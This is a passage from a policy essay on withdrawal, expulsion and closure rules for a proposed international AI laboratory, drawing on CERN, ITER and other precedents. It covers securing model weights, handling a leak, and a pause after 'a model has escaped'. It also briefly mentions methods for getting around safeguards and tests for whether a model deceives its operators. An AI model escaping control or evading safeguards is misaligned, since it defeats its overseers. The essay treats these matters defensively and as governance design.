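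CERN's *Spain quits* records that Spain asked for a further cut of 35 per cent in September 1966 and that CERN's finance committee refused. Spain then gave notice, but in 1968 it asked the council to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. On 2 June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal had taken effect on 31 December 1968. Its membership had therefore been uncertain for the five months between those dates. The council had to improvise because CERN's convention contains no procedure for suspending a notice.

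The 35 per cent cut Spain asked for was small and, on its original share, would have been worth about 1.5 per cent of CERN's budget. The committee refused and so lost Spain's whole contribution for almost fifteen years, although other members might have asked for the same discount if it had agreed.

According to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN*, Spain said it left because it could no longer afford its share of a budget that was rising every year to pay for a new accelerator. It applied to return when CERN expected a flat budget for four years, and became a member again in 1983. This suggests that some governments find a high contribution easier to accept than an unpredictable one. An AI laboratory will have to replace its chips every few years, and could set a spending limit several years ahead to make members' contributions predictable.

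CERN's *Spain rejoins* describes Spain's return as the start of a renaissance in Spanish high-energy physics. CERN has an interest in presenting it that way, but Spain did create a national programme for particle physics in the same year. By 2023 Spain was paying 85.3 million francs, or 7.26 per cent of all members' contributions.

CERN's convention doesn't make clear what Spain owed when it left. CERN returned to the subject decades later in *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012). Pensions are one reason the question is difficult. A physicist who worked at CERN while Spain was helping to fund it may draw a pension for 25 years after retiring, and if Spain doesn't help pay for the pension, the remaining members have to.

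### ITER without the United States, then without Britain

The United States left ITER in 1999, before the project had a treaty. It had been designing the reactor with Euratom, Japan and Russia under a 1992 agreement, but Congress cut off the money in 1998. The other three went on to design a smaller reactor that would cost about half as much. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin.

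It faced no penalty for its absence. Construction hadn't started, so it owed no construction debt, and it came back in time to negotiate the 2006 agreement as a founding member. During the design phase, a country can leave and let others take the risk, then return once the project looks sounder. The founders of an AI laboratory could discourage this by reserving any founders' privileges for states that had paid throughout the preparatory years.

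The 2006 agreement then barred the United States from leaving ITER until 2017, but it didn't guarantee that Congress would fund the US contribution. For 2008 the government asked Congress for about 160 million dollars and got less than 11 million. The United States remained a member and kept its vote, and the other parties had no way to make Congress pay.

Britain left ITER without anyone invoking the withdrawal clause. It had taken part through Euratom, which it left together with the EU in January 2020. Euratom remained a party and still owed the whole European share, so the remaining European countries bore the loss. The trade and cooperation agreement between Britain and the EU would have let Britain rejoin through association with Euratom's research programme. Switzerland was a precedent, since the ITER agreement already applied to it as an associated state. Britain never completed the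 arrangement, and in September 2023 it announced it would spend up to £650 million on its own fusion programme.

The UK government assured Parliament in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2019) that Britain had joined the observatory in its own right and would stay a member whatever happened with the EU. Britain's case suggests a clause for an AI laboratory's convention. If the EU joined on behalf of its member states, any state that later left the EU could take up its own seat within a year and pay its share of the costs.

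### The American exit from IIASA

The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, in 1972 so that scientists from both blocs could study shared problems such as energy and pollution. In that respect, it is closer to an AI safety laboratory than ITER is. Its members were scientific academies and similar bodies, through which governments paid most of its costs.

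The Reagan administration stopped American funding for IIASA in the early 1980s, when officials were worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology through scientific exchanges. The US National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American seat and raised money privately, so American scientists could continue working at IIASA.

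Governments would find it hard to allow such flexibility in a laboratory that holds dangerous models, since a private academy can't guarantee that its researchers will keep state secrets. But it would suit an open programme. If a government withdrew, a university consortium from that country could take over its seat there, pay a reduced contribution, and keep the country's scientists in contact with those of other members until relations improved.

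### Do states pay their exit debts?

When the United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, so it set no stricter terms. Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to WHO, the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which totaled about $260 million. American officials replied that the law didn't require the country to pay before leaving.

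WHO could do little about this. Its usual penalty for non-payment is to suspend a member's vote, which doesn't matter to a country that is leaving. SKAO would have the same difficulty enforcing its rule that a member must settle its obligations before it leaves. The observatory could insist that the state was still a member and keep sending bills, but the state could ignore them.

UNESCO had more success than the WHO with American debts. The United States owed it more than 600 million dollars when it left at the end of 2018, and promised to pay off the arrears when it returned in 2023. It is due to leave again at the end of 2026. Britain has paid the EU tens of billions of pounds under its exit settlement, at a time when it also needed a trade agreement. In both cases the debtor still wanted something from the organisation. A powerful state that wants nothing more can refuse to pay, as the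 United States did with the WHO.

A court or arbitrator can settle how much a former member owes, but some treaties make it hard to bring a case. Any party to a dispute at ESA can take it to three arbitrators, whose award is binding. SKAO's members can go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. At CERN, only disputes between member states can go to the International Court of Justice, so CERN itself couldn't sue a former member there. ITER's parties have to agree to arbitration before it can start, so a former member could decline. An AI laboratory would do better with ESA's rule, although a binding award doesn't guarantee payment.

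A deposit would be safer. Each member could pay its expected contribution for one extra year when it joined, and get it back only after leaving and settling its debts. None of the five withdrawal articles requires a deposit, and it would make joining more expensive, but the laboratory wouldn't have to collect anything from a hostile government.

### How often states leave

*Hello, Goodbye* (Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, 2019) covers 493 international organisations since 1945 and finds about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year across all of them. It tests explanations based on domestic politics, the design of the organisation, and relations between states. Nationalism was not the main factor in past withdrawals, though many people blame it. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when others had already left, and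 when fewer of the members were democracies.

These statistical associations cover all kinds of organisation, most of which own no large machine, so they can't give the odds that a member will leave a laboratory. They are still relevant to choosing members, because if a laboratory admitted rival states, its members' preferences would be more varied from the start, and one departure might encourage another. In a later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states use withdrawal to negotiate changes. Spain fits that argument well, since it requested a discount, then gave notice of withdrawal, and then asked to suspend the notice.

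Past withdrawal rates may also understate the risk that a member leaves. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, about a third as many exits as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted for all countries over seven decades.

### What A's exit would cost the other five

The invented six-member laboratory illustrates how a large member's departure affects the budget and the votes. Suppose the laboratory spends 1 billion euros a year for three years, all on construction, and its convention has no lock-in. Member A, which pays 30 per cent, gives notice in year 1. Under the timing that CERN, ITER and ESA use, it leaves at the end of year 2.

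| Rule on debts | A pays in total (million euros) | Gap in year 3 (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed after departure | 600 | 300 |
| Share of contracts signed up to year 1, as at ESA | 720 | 180 |
| Full construction share, as at ITER | 900 | 0 |

The middle row is for a case in which contracts from year 1 produce bills of 400 million euros in year 3, of which A owes 120 million. With a flat notice period of twelve months, A could leave sooner. If it gave notice in the middle of year 1 and owed nothing more, it would pay only 450 million.

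Suppose A owes nothing after it leaves, and the others decide to keep the budget at 1 billion.

| Member | Share with A | Share without A | Payment in year 3 (million euros) | Increase (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25% | 35.7% | 357 | 107 |
| C | 15% | 21.4% | 214 | 64 |
| D | 12% | 17.1% | 171 | 51 |
| E | 10% | 14.3% | 143 | 43 |
| F | 8% | 11.4% | 114 | 34 |

Each remaining member's bill rises by 43 per cent. A government already struggling to pay may then give notice too, and its departure would raise the others' bills again. The members could instead cut the budget to 700 million, but the laboratory might then have to cancel half-built facilities.

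B also gains a veto over decisions that need two-thirds of the weighted votes. No single member could block these while A belonged to the laboratory. Without A, B holds 35.7 per cent of the votes and the other four members hold 64.3 per cent, so they can't pass such a decision if B opposes it. This would be true even if A paid its full 900 million, because A would still have no vote in year 3.

The convention could prevent the veto by capping any member's vote at 33 per cent and dividing the excess among the others. C, D, E and F would then have 67 per cent together, just enough to outvote B. This cap is an inference from the example. Intelsat also capped votes, but its 40 per cent limit would have left B's veto in place.

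A's vote is a problem during the year or more before it leaves, because A can still join with any other member to block a decision, even a decision about a project that will start after its departure. None of the five withdrawal articles removes a departing member's vote during the notice period. An AI convention could remove that vote on anything that takes effect after the exit date, but let the member vote on matters it still has to pay for.

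A may also ask for some of its money back. If half of its 600 million went into chips with a working life of four years, and the chips are on average two years old, its share of them is worth about 150 million on paper. To pay that out, the laboratory would have to sell machines it was using. SKAO avoids this with a rule that a departing member has no claim on assets or past contributions, and any AI convention should include the same rule.

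If A instead contributed computing time from its own data centre, as members could under the Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, it would take a large part of the laboratory's computers with it when it left, along with any model weights stored there. Following the Space Station's clause on Canada, A could promise in advance to lend or sell its machines to the laboratory for a fixed time at an agreed price. But the machines would still be on A's territory, so the laboratory should keep no restricted weights on them.

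### What a departing member can take

An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A former member that returns one drive may still have a copy on another. Its former partners would see nothing missing, because their own copy would still work.

This weakens the usual deterrents to withdrawal. A member that leaves ITER loses the use of a reactor it helped pay for, but one that leaves an AI laboratory with the latest weights can keep using the model and train it further. It does lose access to later models, which at the current pace soon matter more. At the rate of progress Anthropic estimates, models will handle tasks 64 times as long after two years. The commercial value of a stolen copy therefore falls quickly unless the former member can improve it. The danger may persist, because a model that can help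 someone design a pathogen can still do so two years later, even if newer models are much better at it.

A member that withdraws also takes methods with it. A way of containing a model, or a test for whether it deceives its operators, may fit in a few pages. The other members should usually be glad if a former partner keeps using these, but they have less reason to welcome its use of methods for getting around safeguards or training techniques that make models more capable.

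Finally, a departing member's researchers take home what they have learned. The laboratory can't prevent this, and it would be unwise to try, since many governments will join partly to have their people trained. But it can require staff to sign lifelong confidentiality agreements covering specific secrets. Under SKAO's rules, staff keep their immunity for official acts after they leave the job, except for road traffic offences. An AI convention should also exclude unauthorised disclosure of restricted material, so that a leaker can't claim immunity by saying they acted officially.

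### Clauses for weights and secrets

The next table sets out seven clauses that founders could consider. Those marked "inferred" do not appear in any of the five withdrawal articles.

| Clause | Basis | Could the laboratory enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted weights stay on the laboratory's own computers | Inferred | Yes, except against theft |
| Members' copies run only with digital keys that expire | Inferred | Partly; a state that holds the hardware may break the protection |
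| Secrecy duties continue after withdrawal | Space Station, Art. 19(6) | Only once a breach comes to light |
| The leaver deletes its copies and admits inspectors | Inferred | Hardly; inspectors can't search everywhere |
| Access to restricted models ends on the day of notice | Inferred | Yes, for models the leaver hasn't already copied |
| Licences for safety methods continue | ITER, Annex I, Art. 9.2 | It needs no enforcement |
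| Withdrawal doesn't release the leaver from a promise of peaceful use | Inferred from ITER, Arts. 20 and 26(3) | Only once a breach comes to light |

Keeping all restricted weights in the laboratory is the most effective of these, because it works before anyone decides to leave. Members would have only structured access, which the staff could end by closing a departing member's accounts. But the middle powers would find this rule hard to accept, because a member that couldn't hold the weights would depend on the laboratory instead of on foreign companies. A safety-only laboratory could adopt the rule more easily, since its members want to study the models rather than run their economies on them.

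If members insist on holding copies of the weights, expiring keys would give some protection. The weights would be encrypted, and special chips would decrypt them only while the laboratory kept renewing the key. A member that left would have a file it couldn't use. But it would also have the chips in its own building and unlimited time to attack them, so the laboratory shouldn't count on this method to stop a wealthy state.

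The laboratory could also mark each copy by changing a few of the model's weights so slightly that its answers stayed the same. If a copy appeared on the internet, the marks would identify the member that had received it. They would not help detect a copy that a government used in secret, and further training might make them harder to read.

The Space Station agreement contains the best precedent for keeping information secret after a member withdraws. Whoever hands over sensitive technical data marks it and states the conditions of use, for example that the recipient may use it only for the station. Recipients must prevent unauthorised use or disclosure, and protect classified data at least as well as the government that supplied it. These duties survive withdrawal unless the partners agree otherwise. An AI laboratory could mark weights and attack methods in the same way. The duties could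 expire on a set date for commercial secrets, but not for material that would help someone cause mass harm.

Such a duty relies on the former member's good faith. A breach is easy to prove if the weights turn up in public, but very hard if an intelligence service runs them on its own computers. The duty would still be worth having because it would give officials in the former member state a legal reason to refuse when their colleagues ask for the model, and a breach would count against the government if it ever asked to rejoin.

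Cutting off a member's access on the day it gives notice would protect models that arrive later. Otherwise, the member could spend up to two more years collecting everything the laboratory received, including models that developers had lent on the understanding that all members were committed. The rule can't protect models already at the laboratory, because a careful government would copy what it wanted before giving notice. The laboratory would therefore need to log who accessed what and look for unusual activity at all times.

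A departing member that has lost access to the restricted models will object to paying for them. It would be fair for the laboratory to keep charging the member for computers it bought because the member had promised to pay, and to release the member from the running costs of experiments whose results it can't see. The member could keep its normal share of time in the open programme until it left.

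Requiring a departing member to delete its copies of model weights adds little assurance. Inspectors can watch technicians wipe a known server, but they can't show that no other copy exists, and no government would let them search its intelligence headquarters. It might be better to follow ITER and let the departing member keep using what it already had, under a licence that sets security rules and bans sharing the weights. A government with a lawful copy has less reason to hide it, and might accept visits to the data centre that holds it. This would be acceptable for models of moderate risk, but members should never be given copies of the most dangerous ones.

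The host state needs its own withdrawal rule because, after leaving, it would still control the site where the servers are and could refuse to let the weights out of the country. ITER forbids its host party to withdraw. ESA lets any member leave but requires it to compensate the agency for property lost on its territory, unless the two agree that the agency may keep using it. Compensation wouldn't help much if the host had seized a dangerous model. An AI convention could adopt ITER's ban, keep an encrypted copy of the weights in a second member state, and give the director the power to erase the host's copy. This combination is also inferred, and the director would have to be able to erase the copy without local help.

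### Making it easy or hard to leave

Strict exit rules protect the members who stay, but they deter states that aren't sure the laboratory will succeed. Suppose D pays 120 million euros a year for three years and expects the work to be worth 150 million a year, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the laboratory will turn out to be useless after the first year. D gains a net 30 million in the first year either way.

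If D has to pay for all three years whatever happens, each of the last two years brings an average benefit of 100 million (two-thirds of 150 million) and costs 120 million, a loss of 20 million. Its expected loss over three years is 10 million, so it stays out. If D can leave at once after a bad first year, it has a two-thirds chance of gaining another 60 million, and its expected gain is 70 million. If it must give one year's notice, a failure would cost it 120 million in year 2, which lowers the expected gain to 30 million, but D would still join.

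So a one-year notice period needn't deter a doubtful state, and it gives the other members time to find a replacement or shrink the budget. A binding three-year commitment would keep D out, at least on these figures. A state more confident of success would accept stricter terms and might prefer them, because they would also bind its partners.

The Halden Reactor Project lasted for decades on renewable three-year terms, but its host bore the risk of keeping the reactor going. A laboratory that buys its own computers can't offer members such short terms unless a host takes on the same risk.

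Four of the treaties have lock-ins of six to ten years, which suit accelerators and telescopes that last for decades. AI chips last only about four years, so a four-year lock-in would protect most of the first investment. Members could then commit to each new generation of chips separately, and a government could leave between purchases, when its departure would strand the least equipment. The four-year term is based on the life of the chips, and no existing treaty sets one for that reason.

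CERN's convention offers another way to soften the rule, which is to let a member withdraw from one programme and remain in the laboratory. The council can set a minimum period of participation in a programme only if it also limits what the programme may spend in that period. It can't later change the period or the limit if a participating member votes against the change. Before it joins, a government therefore knows the most it can lose. In an AI laboratory, a state that left a restricted programme but remained a member should also lose access to that programme's results.

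## Suspension, expulsion and closure

The other members of a laboratory may need to act against a government that wants to stay but has stopped paying, leaked a model or invaded a neighbour. They may also eventually have to close the laboratory.

### What members can do to one another

CERN's mildest sanction, the loss of a vote for unpaid contributions, takes effect slowly. It applies only when a member's debt exceeds two years' contributions, so a member that owes the same amount every year and stops paying altogether keeps its vote until the third year. CERN applies the same test to each programme separately, so a state can lose its vote on one accelerator and still vote on everything else.

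A laboratory can also restrict access, so that a member keeps its seat but its scientists can't use certain machines or read certain results. Suspension takes away most of a member's rights for a time, and expulsion ends its membership. CERN's convention has no article on suspension and sets no penalty between the loss of a vote and expulsion. Two-thirds of all members can expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations under the convention.

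CERN has 25 members, and expelling one takes 17 votes in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The expulsion article doesn't stop the accused state from voting, so it can block its own expulsion if eight other members vote no or abstain.

The rule covers only obligations under the convention, such as paying contributions and leaving the staff free from government pressure. A member could attack its neighbour without clearly breaking any of them. The article is a single sentence that provides for no investigation or hearing and leaves open what an expelled state still owes. If expulsion cancelled a state's debts, a government bound by a lock-in period could leave early by breaking the rules. An AI convention should therefore charge an expelled member at least as much as one that withdraws.

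ITER's members have no such rule. The 29 articles of their agreement, as EUR-Lex lists them, cover withdrawal, termination and disputes but not expulsion. The members could fall back on the Vienna Convention, which lets the other parties, by unanimous agreement, end a treaty for a state that has materially breached it. To remove Russia this way, the others would have needed China and India to agree, and Russia would have had to materially breach the ITER agreement itself.

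### Russia at CERN

Cramer argues in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* that the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 weakened the political basis of Europe's large shared laboratories. CERN had the simplest legal position because Russia was an observer and had never been a member. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. On 25 March it announced that CERN's scientists would stop taking part in scientific committees in Russia and Belarus, The Independent reported. In June it said it intended to end CERN's cooperation agreements with both countries, and it made the final decision to do so in December 2023.

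According to CERN (2023), these agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire. The council let them expire on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. The last sanction came almost 33 months after the first.

Estimates of how many scientists this affected vary with the date and with who counts as Russian. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion. Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which has its own agreement with CERN. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* cites a CERN spokesman's September 2024 estimate that fewer than 500 would have to stop working at CERN. The Kyiv Independent's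 *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* gives a figure of about 350 by the end of November.

CERN decided who could stay based on their employer, not their nationality. About 90 scientists found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger at home. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year.

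The financial loss was small for an organisation of CERN's size. Physics Today reports that CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian funding for running experiments, and equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia was going to supply for upgrades. The loss of expertise was harder to measure. Teams spent more than two years passing on their Russian colleagues' knowledge, and CERN's research director thought they had mostly succeeded.

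The council kept its agreement with JINR, an international organisation with 16 member countries. Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget, and critics consider it effectively a Russian institute. CERN allows no new joint projects with it, and only scientists already involved may take part. The two organisations also suspended each other's observer status, as heise online's *CERN* reported.

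Some physicists opposed CERN's break with Russia. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, object that CERN had excluded a country only once before, in 1993, to carry out a binding UN Security Council decision against Serbia and Montenegro. They warn that the excluded scientists may turn to military research. Supporters of the break, such as the Ukrainian physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova, reply that Russian institutes support the war and already work on military projects.

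Hryn'ova's argument would be stronger for an AI laboratory than it is for particle physics. CERN publishes its results, so a hostile government can read them whether or not its physicists work there. An AI laboratory that kept a hostile government's researchers in its restricted programme would give them something they couldn't get elsewhere.

### When the sanctioned state is an owner

Russia was a shareholder in European XFEL, the X-ray laser near Hamburg, and had paid about 27 per cent of its construction cost. The laboratory suspended its existing agreements with Russian institutions and signed no new ones, according to Science|Business. In June 2022 a spokesman said that nobody had yet decided what to do about Russia's membership. T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* describes how Russian scientists had lost access to the laser by 2024.

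FAIR, a particle accelerator project in Darmstadt, has set out its legal problem more openly. Russia signed the founding agreement in October 2010, and the state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, holds Russia's shares in the company building the machine. On 17 March 2022 the other European shareholders froze all activities with Russia (FAIR, 2022). The project cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions and is buying the replacement parts mainly in Europe. But Rosatom is still a shareholder. According to FAIR, independent lawyers found no grounds for excluding it under international or company law.

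Russia remains a full member of ITER, and the EU's sanctions have long contained an exception for the project, according to Science|Business. Russia supplies parts of the superconducting magnets and the vacuum vessel, so expelling it would have forced the other members to find new suppliers. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma.

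| Laboratory | Russia's position in 2022 | What the others stopped | What Russia kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Observer with a cooperation agreement | Observer status at once, all cooperation by November 2024 | Indirect links through JINR |
| European XFEL | Shareholder | Existing and new collaborations | Its membership, as of June 2022 |
| FAIR | Shareholder | Joint activities and supply contracts | Its shares and its place in the convention |
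| European Synchrotron Radiation Facility | Member paying 6% of the budget | Existing and new collaborations | Its membership, as of June 2022 |
| ITER | One of seven members | Little | Full membership |

Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group argues in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) that CERN's example proves the obstacle at ITER is a lack of political will, not the law. She is right that governments could restrict Russia's role in ITER more than they have. But CERN is a weak precedent for removing a member because it has never had to do so.

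CERN needed only to give notice in time because cooperation agreements have an expiry date, which shareholdings do not. An owner may also be able to block its own exclusion, on which a non-member has no vote. To remove an owner, the others may have to buy its shares, which sanctions can make illegal, and they may lose its contribution to running costs and the eventual clean-up.

Freezing cooperation avoids those problems and can be done quickly. DESY, the research centre in Hamburg that helped build European XFEL, suspended its work with Russian and Belarusian institutions and stopped inviting their staff, whatever their nationality, according to DESY's *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine*. But an owner may still have a vote while cooperation with it is frozen, and can use it to obstruct the others for years.

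The founders of an AI laboratory could deal with this in advance. If they set it up as a company, its articles could require a member to sell its shares to the other shareholders on listed grounds, at a price set by a formula. If sanctions forbade paying the member, the money could go into a blocked account. The grounds should include an armed attack on another member, since the usual grounds for breach of a research agreement don't cover that.

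### CFG's plan for discipline

Petropoulos and colleagues think international institutions often lack clear rules for disciplining members, and they cite Russia's veto at the UN. They would let their proposed European laboratory temporarily suspend a member's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expel it. Grounds for expulsion could include transferring technology without authorisation or deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission.

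Investigators can prove a technology leak, at least in principle, but obstruction is much vaguer. A government that keeps voting against a dangerous programme might look obstructive to the states that want it, so the convention should state that no member can be punished for how it votes. It could define obstruction by acts such as turning away inspectors or ordering seconded staff to disobey the director.

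Sanctions also need to fit the offence. Taking away a member's vote is a sensible response to unpaid bills, but it does not stop a leak. A member suspected of copying a model should lose its access within minutes but could keep its vote on unrelated matters during the investigation.

Petropoulos and colleagues don't specify who would investigate or how large a majority it would take to expel a member. The Scaling and Deployment Board, which would already audit security under their plan, could report on a suspected leak, and the members' representatives could then vote on expulsion.

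### If a member copied a restricted model

Suppose that in the invented six-member laboratory, a researcher on secondment from member D copies the weights of a restricted model to a server at a ministry in D. The two-terabyte transfer takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, so an alarm that someone reads the next morning comes too late. If the laboratory limited all outgoing traffic from its secure area to ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days. Guards and searches would still be needed to stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

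The members could agree on a procedure like this one.

| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | Staff block the researcher's account and all of D's access to restricted models | Duty security officer |
| Same day | The laboratory secures its logs and warns the model's developer and the other members | Director |
| Within 30 days | Investigators report, with D's reply attached | Independent experts, none of them from D |
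| Within 60 days | The council restores D's access, suspends D or expels it | The other five members |

The security officer has to act before anyone knows whether D's government ordered the theft. Blocking the accounts of D's other researchers is unfair if their colleague acted alone, but they would lose only a few weeks' work. The investigators would mainly have to find out whether the government was involved. If it wasn't, D could help by seizing the server and prosecuting the researcher. Refusing to let anyone examine the server would count heavily against D.

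The result could depend on how votes are counted. If expulsion requires two-thirds of the six members by headcount, four of the other five must vote for it. Barring D from voting makes no difference, because two-thirds of five, rounded up, is also four.

If votes are weighted by contribution, B and D together hold 37 per cent, enough to block D's expulsion. Excluding D from the vote would leave B with 25 of the remaining 88 points, or 28 per cent, which is too little to block it. But A's 30 points would become 34 per cent, enough for A to protect D alone. One vote per member is therefore better for expulsion decisions, because a government should not be able to protect an ally by contributing more money.

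Voting by headcount doesn't help much if A is the thief. The others would have the votes to expel A but would lose 300 million euros a year, and a government that now expects to pay 80 million may find reasons to doubt the evidence. The convention should allow a long suspension in which the member loses its access and vote but still has to pay. The others could then punish A without immediately cutting their own budget, although A might stop paying anyway.

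The laboratory can immediately revoke accounts and encryption keys and cancel visits and future deliveries, but it can't recover the copy or erase what D's researchers know about how the model works. It may not regain the developer's trust, and other developers may withdraw their models when they hear what happened.

Expulsion could make the leak harder to contain. An expelled government has little reason to admit inspectors, while a suspended one may admit them to get its rights back. I would suspend D first and offer to restore its access in stages if it handed over the server and accepted inspections. I would expel it if it refused or did the same thing again. Its duty to keep the model secret should continue whether it is suspended or expelled.

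### How a laboratory closes

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2015 had ceased to exist. Her figures cover two world wars and organisations of every kind, so they don't give the odds that a modern laboratory will close. But they are a good reason to write the closure rules at the start, while the members are on good terms.

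CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five members, and its members can agree to dissolve it at any time. Unless they arrange something else, Switzerland, where CERN has its seat, is responsible for selling the organisation's assets and paying its debts. The members at the time of closure share any surplus in proportion to everything they have paid since they joined. They cover any deficit in proportion to their contributions for the current year.

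Under these two formulas, length of membership affects a member's share of a surplus but not its share of a debt. Suppose two members each pay 100 million francs a year, but one has belonged for nine years and the other for one. If they have 50 million to share, the older member gets 45 million and the newer one 5 million. If they owe 50 million, each pays 25 million.

Under this article, a state that leaves before closure shares in neither the surplus nor the deficit. Members who expect a deficit therefore have a reason to leave early, and those who remain would have to pay all of it. An AI convention could prevent this by charging any state that left in the two years before closure its normal share of the deficit.

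The ITER agreement allows much more time, because its members will have to dismantle a radioactive machine. They can end it early only if all of them agree, and they must leave enough time to shut down the reactor and enough money to decommission it. If the agreement is due to expire, the council has to settle the arrangements at least six years beforehand, according to Garant's *Article 24*. An AI laboratory could empty its data centre in months, but guards would have to stay until technicians had dealt with every copy of every dangerous model. The laboratory would need its own fund for this work, because the members may have stopped paying by the time it is finished.

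### Weights, computers and unpublished findings

CERN's rule would be dangerous for an AI laboratory because the host state's officials would run the liquidation and take charge of the servers, and they could copy the model weights before selling the machines. The laboratory should deal with the weights before the liquidation begins, while its own security staff still control the building and representatives of several members can watch.

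The laboratory should delete borrowed models in front of the developer's staff and destroy the drives, because deleted data can sometimes be recovered. The laboratory's own low-risk models could go to all the members, or to the public if the release rules allow it.

If someone has already stolen a copy of a dangerous model, defenders might later need the original to find out what the stolen copy can do. Instead of destroying every copy, the members could keep one encrypted copy offline and divide the key into five parts, held by five states, so that any three could open it together. No single government could then use the model, and the members could still open it if one or two parts were lost. But three allies could open it for their own purposes, so the members should keep a copy only if they have good reason to think that a stolen one exists.

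The computers can be sold and the proceeds shared like any other surplus. But computers lose value quickly, and export controls may limit who can buy them, so a lender would be unwise to treat them as security for a long loan.

When the laboratory closes, its unpublished findings should go to people who can use them. It could publish those that carry little risk and give the rest to national AI safety institutes in the member states, with the date when each secret is due for review. It should also preserve its access logs. If one of its models appeared years later, investigators would need the logs to find out who had been able to copy it, because they could no longer ask the laboratory.

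### Who could order a pause

The members will sometimes want to suspend the laboratory's work without closing it, for example after a model has escaped or while they investigate a leak. A director who can halt a single experiment should also be able to halt all work on restricted models, because one security flaw may affect every experiment. Security staff and researchers trying to contain the problem would have to keep working.

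The host state's safety inspectors could order a pause if the convention applied the host's containment rules to the laboratory. A developer could withdraw its own model but not stop work on anyone else's. The council should be able to order a general pause by a simple majority, since waiting for a two-thirds majority could take too long.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a way to make some of these decisions in advance. Their Responsible Governance Plan would list events that trigger stricter oversight, such as a model reaching a certain level of capability, and the measures that follow. Those measures could include a pause, which members would then have agreed to before they knew whose programme it would stop.

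A pause also needs safeguards against misuse. Members should keep paying during a pause, so that a government short of money has no financial reason to invent safety concerns. For open research that involves no dangerous models, the pause could end after 30 days unless the council renews it. Restricted work should stay stopped until the council votes to restart it, even if that takes months.
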